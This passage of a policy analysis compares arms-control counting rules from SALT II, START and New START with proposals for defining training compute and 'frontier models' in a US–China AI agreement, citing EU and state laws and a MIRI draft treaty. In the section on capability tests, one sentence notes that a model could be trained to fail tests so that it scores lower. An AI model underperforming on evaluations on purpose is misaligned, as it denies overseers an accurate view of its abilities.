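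In the 1977 meeting, Carter pointed out that a country could get around such a rule by testing a new missile with one warhead and later fitting it with MIRVs that it had already tested on another missile. SALT II made this harder by restricting new types of ICBM and by freezing the number of reentry vehicles on existing types at the highest number tested by May 1, 1979. If a single-warhead missile had a device for aiming the warhead after the booster had finished, the reentry vehicle had to make up at least half the throw-weight, which left less capacity for adding others later.

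The drafters also saw that a country could rehearse releasing ten warheads by putting a missile through the maneuvers while it carried only six, so the treaty limited the maneuvers in a test as well as the warheads.

### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The type rule caused a dispute over two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* reported to Kissinger in 1976 that Derazhnya and Pervomaysk had 180 launchers, all of the type the Americans associated with the SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others held older SS-11s without MIRVs, but there was no hard evidence of how many held each. Soviet negotiators said most held missiles without MIRVs, and they wanted to treat the two fields as a special case.

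Carter asked them to count all 180. Gromyko called the issue "artificially contrived" and insisted that satellites could tell the two kinds of launcher apart by their visible features. He agreed anyway because Carter had dropped a proposal to limit how many heavy missiles could have MIRVs, but he called the decision "quite painful." A single sentence in the treaty requires every ICBM launcher in the two areas to be counted.

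If the Soviet account in 1976 was true, the rule would count at least 91 launchers as multiple-warhead launchers when they were not, using up about 11 percent of the Soviet allowance of 820. Moscow probably accepted this loss because it gained something it wanted more, and because the alternative was to let Americans look inside the silos.

American silos raised a similar problem. In November 1978, Soviet negotiators complained that they could not tell launchers for the single-warhead Minuteman II from launchers for the Minuteman III, which had MIRVs. The shelters that the Americans put over silos during construction made this harder. The United States maintained that the shelters were protection from the weather, but stopped using them in May 1979. SALT II then banned shelters that impede verification and required newly built or converted launchers to be distinguishable from the outside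 by the kind of missile they were for.

### Differences that a satellite can see

Bombers needed another rule, because countries often use the same aircraft for several purposes. The treaty lists the existing heavy bombers as the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev. But the Soviet Union used 31 of its Myasishchev planes as tankers, to refuel other aircraft in flight.

Under SALT II, a plane of a heavy bomber type counted as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences," meaning visible features that showed it could not do a heavy bomber's job. New paint would not have been enough, because a repainted plane can still drop bombs. The Soviet Union promised to modify its 31 tankers in this way within six months of the treaty taking effect.

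The standard was lower for telling existing bombers with long-range cruise missiles from those without. Any difference visible from outside was enough. The US Air Force later added rounded extensions to the wing roots of its B-52Gs with cruise missiles, mainly so that Soviet satellites could identify them.

The Soviet bomber that Americans called Backfire did not fit this system. The two governments disagreed about whether it could reach the United States. That depended partly on whether the Soviet Union chose to refuel it in flight. The treaty does not name the Backfire, but Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that it was a medium-range aircraft, that the Soviet Union would not give it intercontinental range, and that production would not increase. He confirmed orally that the rate would stay at or below 30 a year. Brezhnev's promise covered questions that the bomber's visible features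 could not settle, and Carter treated it as essential to the deal.

### The 5 percent test

Under SALT II, each side could test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, which had to be light. The negotiators therefore had to decide how much engineers could change an old missile before it counted as new. They agreed that a missile was new if it differed from those tested by May 1, 1979 in its number of stages or in the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage. It was also new if its length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight differed by more than 5 percent, with some exceptions for lighter payloads. A missile based on one 20 meters long could measure from 19 to 21 meters and still be the same type.

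The drafters also had to let a country adjust its one new missile during testing. The missile's measurements became fixed at the 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner. From then on, the 5 percent limit applied to that missile too.

The test was less exact than it looked, because the treaty did not list the lengths or weights of existing missiles. Each government had to estimate these figures for the other's missiles before it could measure a 5 percent change. Throw-weight is especially hard to estimate from a distance, which later contributed to a dispute over the Soviet SS-25.

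### Interpretations and a shared database

SALT II came with a long set of "agreed statements" and "common understandings" that explain the treaty article by article. Unlike the American statement of 1972, these interpretations were commitments by both governments. Many replace an adjective with a number or a test. A "significant increase" in test launchers means 15 percent or more, and "normal deployment requirements" for missiles means one missile at each launcher. Others remove doubtful cases by name. The Soviet Union had questioned the status of 177 abandoned American launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles, and a common understanding excludes them.

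Some of these definitions needed further clarification. Throw-weight includes the mechanism that releases the warheads and "other appropriate devices," but a device that adds much speed is hard to distinguish from another rocket stage. A further understanding therefore excludes devices that can add more than 1,000 meters per second. Other terms stayed vague, such as "normal construction schedule," which means one consistent with each side's past or present practice.

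One of the common understandings is a short glossary that pairs the two countries' names for the same missiles. For example, the Soviet RS-18 is the American SS-19. These pairs would have been much harder to misread than a translated phrase such as "heavy missile," because each referred to a missile both sides had watched in flight.

The two governments also exchanged a database of their forces in ten categories. The database listed agreed figures for November 1, 1978, and each side added its own for the day of signing. In the seven and a half months between those dates, the number of Soviet launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs rose from 576 to 608. The two sides were to review changes at every regular session of the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that also dealt with questions about compliance.

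A database can test definitions as well as record numbers. If two governments apply the same rules to the same force and get different totals, they have found a disagreement before the limits take effect.

### One small force under the rules

Suppose a country has the force in the table below. Its 100 newer silos all look the same, but 40 hold a missile tested with six warheads and 60 hold an older single-warhead missile. It also has five tankers that look exactly like its bombers.

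| Part of the force | Overall ceiling | 1,320 ceiling | 1,200 ceiling | 820 ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 newer silos | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 visibly different silos with single-warhead missiles | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 32 submarine tubes for a missile tested with seven warheads | 32 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 8 bombers visibly modified for long-range cruise missiles | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 unmodified bombers | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
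| 5 tankers | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **207** | **140** | **132** | **100** |

The country has 72 missiles with MIRVs, but the treaty counts 132. It can lower its totals by making different types of planes and silos easy to tell apart. For example, altering the tankers so that they visibly cannot carry bombs would reduce the overall count to 202. If the eight bombers with cruise missiles had looked like the other aircraft, all 25 aircraft would have counted toward the 1,320 ceiling, bringing the total under that ceiling to 157.

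The table also shows a weakness of presuming the worst. If the country replaced the 60 single-warhead missiles in its newer silos with the six-warhead type, it would add 300 warheads without changing any counted total. Once a launcher counts as if it held the more dangerous missile, keeping the less dangerous one in it does not lower the owner's count.

### Bomber counts that both sides knew were wrong

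SALT II never entered into force. Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says both countries honored the treaty's terms until 1986, although Washington had by then accused Moscow of some violations.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited warheads as well as launchers. Its text, reproduced by the human rights organization Equipo Nizkor, sets ceilings for warheads "attributed" to missiles and bombers, meaning that the number is a convention. The treaty also limits the total throw-weight of each side's ballistic missiles to 3,600 metric tons, a kind of limit Schlesinger had sought in the 1970s.

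The attributed numbers for bombers were deliberately low. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads, although it could carry up to 20. A Soviet one counted as 8 and could carry up to 16. These discounts applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers of this kind. A bomber equipped only for bombs and short-range missiles counted as a single warhead, even if it could carry more than a dozen. Negotiators could accept these low counts because bombers take hours to reach their targets and can be recalled, which makes them poorly suited to a surprise attack.

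New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, simplified the rule further. It counted the actual number of reentry vehicles on deployed missiles, which inspectors could check on a sample of missiles, but it counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead. Bombers usually carried no nuclear weapons in peacetime, so counting actual loads would have given a total near zero. Counting the weapons available for them would have required inspecting storage sites. The three treaties give very different results for 60 American bombers that can each carry 20 cruise missiles.

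| Treaty | How 60 such bombers count |
|---|---|
| SALT II | 60 delivery vehicles, with no count of warheads |
| START | 600 warheads |
| New START | 60 warheads |
| Actual capacity | 1,200 warheads |

The errors did little harm to either agreement because both governments knew about them in advance and could allow for them elsewhere in the bargain. The negotiators also disagreed about how much checking the rules needed. According to the PIR Center (2021), a Russian research organization, the United States at first wanted an unlimited exchange of telemetry, the data that missiles transmit during tests, while the Russians saw no value in measures that did not verify a specific provision. The PIR Center also considers the additional combined limit on deployed and non-deployed launchers a Russian achievement, because it reduced how quickly either side could expand its deployed force. New START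 expired on February 5, 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

### What carries over to data centers and models

A limit on the number of data centers above a certain electrical capacity would work much like a count of silos. Two governments could strengthen it by adapting the ban on silo shelters into a promise not to disguise the power supply or cooling of a counted site. But a silo holds one missile, while a data center can train a new model one month and serve customers the next. So the limit would resemble the overall ceiling in SALT II, which restricted the size of a force without showing what was inside the launchers.

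An agreement could also presume the worst. If a company trained a restricted model in one hall of a data center, the agreement could count every hall of the same design. The Soviet Union could tolerate having some 90 harmless launchers counted against it, but data center owners might find such a rule harder to accept, because most halls at a commercial site may do nothing that worries a rival. They would want some observable difference, like the alterations to the tankers, to show that a hall is unsuitable for training. The most likely candidate is the absence of very fast connections between large groups of chips. Those connections are inside the building, so checking for them would require inspectors or on-site sensors.

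AI chips do have types. They are mass-produced to named designs with measurable properties such as speed and memory. An agreement could list existing chips by name and apply something like the 5 percent test to their successors. It could also use the largest cluster of chips that either country operates at signing as a yardstick, as SALT II used the SS-19. This yardstick would give both sides a reason to finish their biggest projects before signing.

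Written interpretations would be the easiest part to copy, since they depend on drafters, not satellites. Both governments would have to accept each one, because a definition announced by one side could fail as the American definition of "heavy" did. The governments could also exchange trial lists of data centers before signing. If Washington counted 40 Chinese sites and Beijing counted 25, negotiators would know which words to clarify.

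The type rule does not work for AI models. A missile has to fly in the open before its owner can rely on it, but a laboratory can test a model in private. Publishing a model would come closest to a flight test, because outsiders could examine it, but a government that wanted a decisive lead might never publish its best one. There is also nothing like a length or diameter to measure. Two models that take up the same storage can have very different abilities, and further training can change what a model does without changing its size. Even an unchanged model can become more capable if its owner gives it better tools or more time to compute.

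Exact copies of a model form a type more uniform than any type of missile. A government could identify them by a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's file. But changing a single number in the file changes the fingerprint, so a rule based on fingerprints would count a trivial edit as a new type, just as it would a major advance. Negotiators who wanted to limit models would need to count something that goes into making them, such as the computation used in training.

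## Defining training compute

Laws and treaty proposals that try to identify dangerous AI models mostly rely on training compute. President Biden's revoked executive order on AI used a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, and California and New York law now use the same number. Two honest engineers can reach totals on opposite sides of this limit for the same model because they disagree about which operations to count.

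The terms for training compute are easy to confuse. English speakers use "compute" for both a total and a speed, and "FLOPs" (operations) differs by one capital letter from "FLOPS" (operations per second). In Chinese, 算力 usually refers to computing capacity, while 计算量 refers to an amount of computation. A translator who turned a limit of 10²⁶ operations into one of 10²⁶ operations per second would make it useless, because reaching that speed would take about 100 billion of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips.

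### Counting from the model and from the hardware

One method needs only the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. A model's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more. That gives

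training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the total is 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just under the limit.

The formula depends on two conventions that a treaty would have to state. The first is how to count operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, to match the way chipmakers report speed. Counting the pair as one would halve every total. The second is which parameters to count. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters belong in the formula. If the model above had 2 trillion parameters, 400 billion of them active, an engineer who used the larger number would get 4.8 × 10²⁶.

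The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves, typically 20 to 60 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A laboratory that runs 100,000 of them at 40 percent utilization for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) performs about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. These chips could complete the first project in 28 days.

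When outsiders apply both methods to the same model, the results often differ. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It suggests that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the hardware estimate for the first project were 1.4 times the model estimate, it would be 1.34 × 10²⁶ and the geometric mean would be 1.14 × 10²⁶, so the choice of method alone would take the project over the limit.

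Some of the gap can come from calculations that laboratories repeat to save memory. They often throw away intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole first pass through the model raises the six operations per parameter to eight, and the first project's total to 1.28 × 10²⁶. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from an association of leading AI companies, leaves out these repeated operations because they don't make the model more capable. But an inspector reading activity records from the chips would see them, and might accuse an honest laboratory of underreporting.

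Existing texts also allow quite different margins of error. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept estimates within 30 percent, so a reported 9.6 × 10²⁵ could mean anything from 6.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁶. That margin is acceptable for a regulator deciding which companies to question, but two rival states would need to agree in advance whether a breach occurs when the best estimate passes the limit or only when the lowest plausible estimate does.

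### What belongs in the total

The European Commission's guidelines on the EU's AI Act use "training compute" in two senses. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. For ordinary general-purpose models, the term means the operations that directly contribute to changing the parameters. The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk." For deciding whether a model poses that risk, the term means the cumulative total, which as a general rule covers everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. A negotiator who borrowed the term would have to specify which meaning to use.

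In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) explains that this takes compute to generate attempts, update the parameters and evaluate the results. If reinforcement learning adds 30 percent to the first project's compute, the total rises from 9.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁶ and passes the limit.

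A rule that counted only the updates could bring the project's total back under the threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. If the laboratory trains on one in every 20 tokens it generates, and evaluation takes almost no compute, the updates make up only 13 percent of the reinforcement learning compute. The project's total would then be 9.98 × 10²⁵ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that learned by playing against itself, is a more extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on it took about 10¹¹, so counting only the updates would miss more than 99 percent of the compute. They would count both, because the moves were useful mainly for training that particular program.

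**Synthetic data.** Laboratories increasingly train models on text that other models have written. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate such data, including samples the laboratory discards, unless the data are publicly accessible. If the first project uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate private data, its total reaches about 1.45 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That added compute would let a model of the same size generate 25 trillion tokens, most of which the laboratory might reject.

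Erben and colleagues would generally leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data, since anyone can reuse the data for another model, though they acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data among the things to count. The European exemption for public data is practical, because developers often can't tell which text on the internet came from a model. It could also let a laboratory subtract 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP from its total by publishing its data. Rivals would be less tempted to do this, because the other side could train on the data too.

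In **distillation**, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher." The European Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher toward the student's total. If the first project's model learned from the one that took 90 days on 100,000 chips, this rule would leave out about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the student's total.

Counting a teacher model's training compute toward each of its students would include the same compute in ten totals if the teacher had ten students. Leaving it out does little harm if the agreement already covers the teacher. It leaves serious gaps when the teacher predates the agreement or belongs to someone else, since a laboratory could train a student on a rival's model without paying for any of that model's training.

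**Failed runs and experiments.** The Frontier Model Forum's definition of training compute excludes versions of a model that a laboratory discards, and the European Commission's excludes experiments that improve a model only through lessons learned by humans. Both rules make sense for measuring a finished model, but a government worried about its rival's progress would want to know about a large program of experiments even if none of the resulting models was kept. The European wording leaves it unclear how to treat experiments that AI systems themselves design and learn from.

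**Merged and continued models.** A laboratory can combine the parameters of several models or resume training an old one. The European Commission adds the compute used to produce any parameters that a developer reuses, so if a laboratory pauses a run and resumes it a month later, the earlier operations still count. Erben and colleagues point out that simple addition can exaggerate a combined model's capability. If a developer builds one model out of ten that each took 10²⁵ FLOP, the sum is 10²⁶, but the result may be little more capable than the best of the ten. For this kind of combination they would count only the largest component, though they admit that developers could abuse the rule.

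According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, further training by the original developer never creates a new model, but another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for a new one if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the first project, that threshold would be 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, counting only the 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

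**Number precision.** Chips can work with numbers of different lengths, and halving the length roughly doubles the speed. If the 100,000 H100s had used 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, they would have done about 6.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days instead of 3.1 × 10²⁶. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count every operation equally, whatever its precision. This rule probably tracks capability better than the other available rules, because Erben and colleagues report that models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at 16 and 32 bits.

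The table adds up the first project's compute under these choices, assuming the laboratory spent 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on experiments, as much as on the main training run.

| What counts | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Main training run | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning (30 percent more) | 1.25 × 10²⁶ |
| Private synthetic data | 1.45 × 10²⁶ |
| Experiments | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Training the teacher model | 5.5 × 10²⁶ |

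All five totals describe the same finished model, and the largest is nearly six times the smallest.

### The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues

The most detailed proposal for using compute in a treaty between the United States and China comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organization that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe the numbers in their draft as best guesses:

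| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exceptions |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned, apart from specific exceptions |
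| Cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in declared facilities, under monitoring |

The first project's main run is 96 times the ban's compute limit, and Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the limit. They set the limit low because better methods will let developers do more with the same compute.

The limit on clusters is the draft's most useful idea for a counting rule, because the number of chips determines how fast total compute can grow. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, using 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization. A cheater with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore reach the monitored range quickly, but would need years to reach the banned one.

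A hundred such clusters working together would get there in a week, so the draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a fast connection or are networked for the same job. Finding small clusters would still be difficult. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect real difficulty finding sites with fewer than 100.

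Because the draft agreement limits runs and the European rules classify models, a laboratory that trained an unsuccessful model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and deleted it would break the agreement but add nothing to any European total. However, the draft's definitions have no rule for adding up successive runs on one model, so twenty runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on an older model would total 1.8 × 10²⁴ without any run exceeding its limit. Inspectors could refuse to approve these runs, but they would have no agreed limit on the total to cite.

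The draft also requires the parties to make a worst-case assumption, as SALT II did with missiles. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorization, they are to assume that it is trying to build superintelligence. To account for numerical precision, the draft counts the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to bit length, 32-bit operations count double and 8-bit operations still count in full.

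### How well compute tracks the danger

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. Developers can, however, plan how much compute they will use. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know one to three weeks before the main run begins that a model will exceed a compute threshold, and such runs typically last two to six months. A rival that learned of the plan could therefore respond before the model was finished.

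Large projects also leave traces in chip purchases and electricity use. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, note that the total compute a customer uses is an upper bound on any single run. If a rival knew only that a laboratory had 100,000 H100s for 90 days, it could calculate a maximum of 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full utilization with 16-bit numbers. That is eight times the first project's main run, so the bound could rule out a much larger project but could not show whether this one had stayed under 10²⁶ FLOP.

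Current thresholds depend on developers' own reports for exact figures. *FLOP around and find out LLM training workload size* argues that rivals could not accept this and would need a technical way to estimate the size of a training run. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer* suggests starting with the activity counters already built into AI chips and creating a shared measurement body, like the one that maintains the world's standard units. Such a body could settle how to read the counters, but governments would still have to decide which operations to include.

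The larger problem is that total training compute may not indicate how capable a model is. When European legislators wrote the AI Act, the initial training on large amounts of text accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind policy staff. Since then, reinforcement learning has produced large gains with little compute. It raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent, using about a fifth as much compute as the model's initial training. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on a test of difficult science questions, against 48 percent for GPT-4o, with probably less than 10 percent more training compute. The second comparison is weaker because it isn't certain that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, and o1 also used more computation before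 answering.

These results weaken the case for any rule that adds up operations, even one that includes all the reinforcement learning. An operation used for reinforcement learning may contribute far more to capability than one used for initial training, but such a rule counts them equally. Negotiators could give them different weights, but researchers don't know what the weights should be.

Compute used after training, for example to sample many answers and choose the best, is a harder problem. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that existing thresholds ignore it. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses far more compute to answer. The figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold reduction would take a project's training compute from the edge of the American threshold to a hundredth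 of it.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes counting both kinds of compute by taking a weighted sum of their logarithms:

score = *a* × log(training compute) + *b* × log(inference compute).

With equal weights, a model with 10²⁶ FLOP of training and 10²⁴ of inference gets the same score as one with 10²⁵ of each. The formula captures the trade-off, but two governments would have to agree on the weights and on whether to count inference compute per answer or over the model's lifetime. They would also have to measure inference compute. Ansari assessed twenty ways of monitoring or controlling it and found none adequate against a capable state that runs the models itself.

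Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these facts but dispute their implications. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that a threshold should only identify models for closer scrutiny, and that tests of each model should then determine its developer's obligations. Erben and colleagues reply to critics that the European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. They say a training threshold is not meant to cover inference by a model's users, but they would count inference that forms part of training. Epoch AI also expects the biggest spenders to keep producing the most capable models. Even Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen.

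This is a good defense of thresholds in domestic law, where a regulator can demand more information and correct its mistakes. It applies only partly to rival states. They could use a compute threshold to decide which projects to declare and discuss, but no neutral body could add a dangerous project that fell below it. In the MIRI draft, a technical body can change the thresholds, but either the United States or China can veto a change. A threshold that triggered sabotage would be even riskier, because one side could attack an unremarkable model that took a lot of compute and ignore a more capable one that took less.

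### Whom each rule favors

American companies have many more advanced AI chips than Chinese ones, partly because of export controls, so the counting rule affects which side gives up more. Suppose one side has the equivalent of 5 million H100s and the other 500,000, and they agree to a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per model. At 40 percent utilization, either side can reach the limit in about a month with 100,000 chips. During that month, the first side has 4.9 million chips left for other work and the second has 400,000. The first side's advantage in available chips therefore rises from 10 to 1 to about 12 to 1.

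If experiments don't count, the side with more chips can use the extra chips to search for better training methods and then apply them in a run that stays under the limit. If inference doesn't count either, it can run more copies of the finished model and let each one reason for longer. Washington would therefore have reason to prefer a narrow definition of training compute, and Beijing a broad one or a limit on total chips. Their positions could reverse if Chinese laboratories learned to train equally capable models with much less compute.

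Excluding the teacher model's compute from a distilled model's total helps a side that is behind, if it can get enough output from its rival's models. It also helps a side that already owns a very large model when the agreement takes effect. Both governments might therefore support the exclusion, each expecting to gain more than the other.

Counting lower-precision operations as less compute favors whichever side has newer chips or more skill at low-precision training. If an 8-bit operation counted as half of a 16-bit one, that side could perform twice as many operations under the same limit by training in 8-bit. Counting all operations equally would remove this advantage.

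### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration that no government has proposed. It defines how to count training compute and leaves the limit to a separate article. The first project's total would be about 1.45 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the hardware estimate were no higher. The total excludes experiments, but each side has to report them, so a large research program would still be visible.

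> "Training compute" (训练计算量) means the total number of arithmetic operations, not operations per second, that developers use to produce a model. Each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation, whatever the precision of the numbers. The total includes all operations that (a) adjust the model's parameters; (b) generate or score attempts in reinforcement learning, including discarded attempts; (c) generate synthetic data for the model, including discarded data, unless the data were public before the model's training began; or (d) produce a teacher model's outputs for the model to imitate. It also includes the training compute of any earlier model whose parameters the developer reuses or merges, counting shared training once. The total excludes the training of teacher and scoring models, tests of the finished model, calculations that a developer repeats only to save memory, and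 experiments that supply neither parameters nor data to the model. Every six months, each Party shall report the total number of operations that its developers have used for such experiments. All training on the same parameters counts toward one total, regardless of pauses or changes of site, owner or developer. The developer shall estimate the total from the model and, separately, from the hardware, applying these inclusions and exclusions to both estimates. The higher estimate counts. If it exceeds the lower one by more than 50 percent, the Party shall explain the difference within 30 days.

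## Defining a frontier model

Two governments that agree on how to count training compute still have to decide which models their agreement covers. American laws usually call such models "frontier models." Negotiators could define the term by a fixed compute threshold, a position relative to the best existing models, results on named tests, or a list of models or developers.

### Four definitions and three models

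Three hypothetical models show how much the choice matters. Suppose testers score AI models from 0 to 100, and the best model on the market scores 80 and took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

- The distilled model is a small one that learned to imitate the market leader. It took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 76.
- The internal model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scores 95. Its laboratory uses it for research and has not released it.
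- The open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters for anyone to download. It took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scores 72, which puts it some months behind the leader.

| Definition | Distilled model | Internal model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| Within 10 points of the best released model | Covered | Covered | Covered |
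| Within 10 points of the best model, released or not | Missed | Covered | Missed |
| At least 75 on agreed tests | Covered | Covered, if testers have access | Missed |
| Named on a list | Covered once both sides add it | Missed, because outsiders don't know it exists | Covered once both sides add it |

The compute threshold is the only one of these tests that a laboratory can apply before training begins. But it misses distilled models, which are nearly as capable as the models they were trained to imitate.

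A relative definition keeps up with progress without needing amendment. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) describes a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most capable models in use. Negotiators would have to decide which models to compare and how close counts as a match. Suppose they set a margin of 10 points when two models are publicly known and a laboratory has a third that it hasn't disclosed. If the better of the known models scores 80, the threshold is 70, and all three models are above it. If the laboratory then reveals its model, which scores 95, the threshold rises to 85 and the other two no longer qualify, although their capabilities haven't changed. This means that one side's breakthrough would release its rival's older models from the agreement.

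Capability tests come closest to measuring what governments fear, but they require a working model, and a rival considering sabotage wants to know about a project before one exists. The tests also depend on an honest attempt to bring out the model's full abilities. A laboratory could lower the score by withholding useful tools or by training the model to fail.

A list of named models is the easiest definition to understand, and a government can act against a named model without defining a broader category. For example, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. SALT II could name missile types because each side had observed the other's missiles in flight, but outsiders can't name a model that a laboratory has kept secret. Listing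 developers instead of models would help with known laboratories, but not with new or secret ones.

### American and European definitions

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a fixed compute threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, so a model that could only forecast the weather would not qualify, however much compute its training used.

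The law then sorts developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" took in more than $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. It must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish basic facts about each new model they release and report serious incidents.

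New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, now has the same compute threshold and revenue test, as New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows. The version that legislators passed in 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), instead defined a frontier model as one that used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million worth of compute. It also covered models distilled from such a model if their own compute cost more than $5 million.

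That earlier text would have covered the distilled model in the example. If renting an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and training achieves 40 percent utilization, the model's compute costs about $28 million. But because the test was in dollars, cheaper chips alone could have taken a model out of the definition. At $2 an hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, and at $1.40 it costs $98 million. The clause also applied only to students of a model above the main threshold, so if a laboratory had distilled a model twice, the second student would not have been covered.

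New York dropped the clause on distilled models in a political compromise after Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the revenue test replaced one based on compute, so a laboratory that trains very large models but has little revenue now avoids the stricter duties.

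California officials may still have to decide how the law treats distilled and open-weight models. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, argues that the state may need to count a teacher model's compute toward the total for the student model distilled from it. He also asks how the law applies when a company fine-tunes an open-weight model such as Alibaba's Qwen. The law seems to count the compute used in the original training, but Alibaba has not disclosed that figure. If the total exceeded 10²⁶ operations, Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, might technically become a frontier developer by adapting it for customer service. Curl suggests counting all the compute but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. An agreement between the United States and China would also have to settle which government is responsible for a Chinese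 model that an American company has modified.

The EU's AI Act combines a relative definition with a compute threshold. Its stricter rules apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk," mainly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses this risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that the model is an exception. California's threshold is ten times higher (Davis Polk, 2025). The distilled and open-weight models in the example fall between the two thresholds, so both could correctly be classified as frontier models under the EU's definition but not under California's.

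The U.S. government uses capability tests to define a frontier model. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to develop a classified way of measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models." Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

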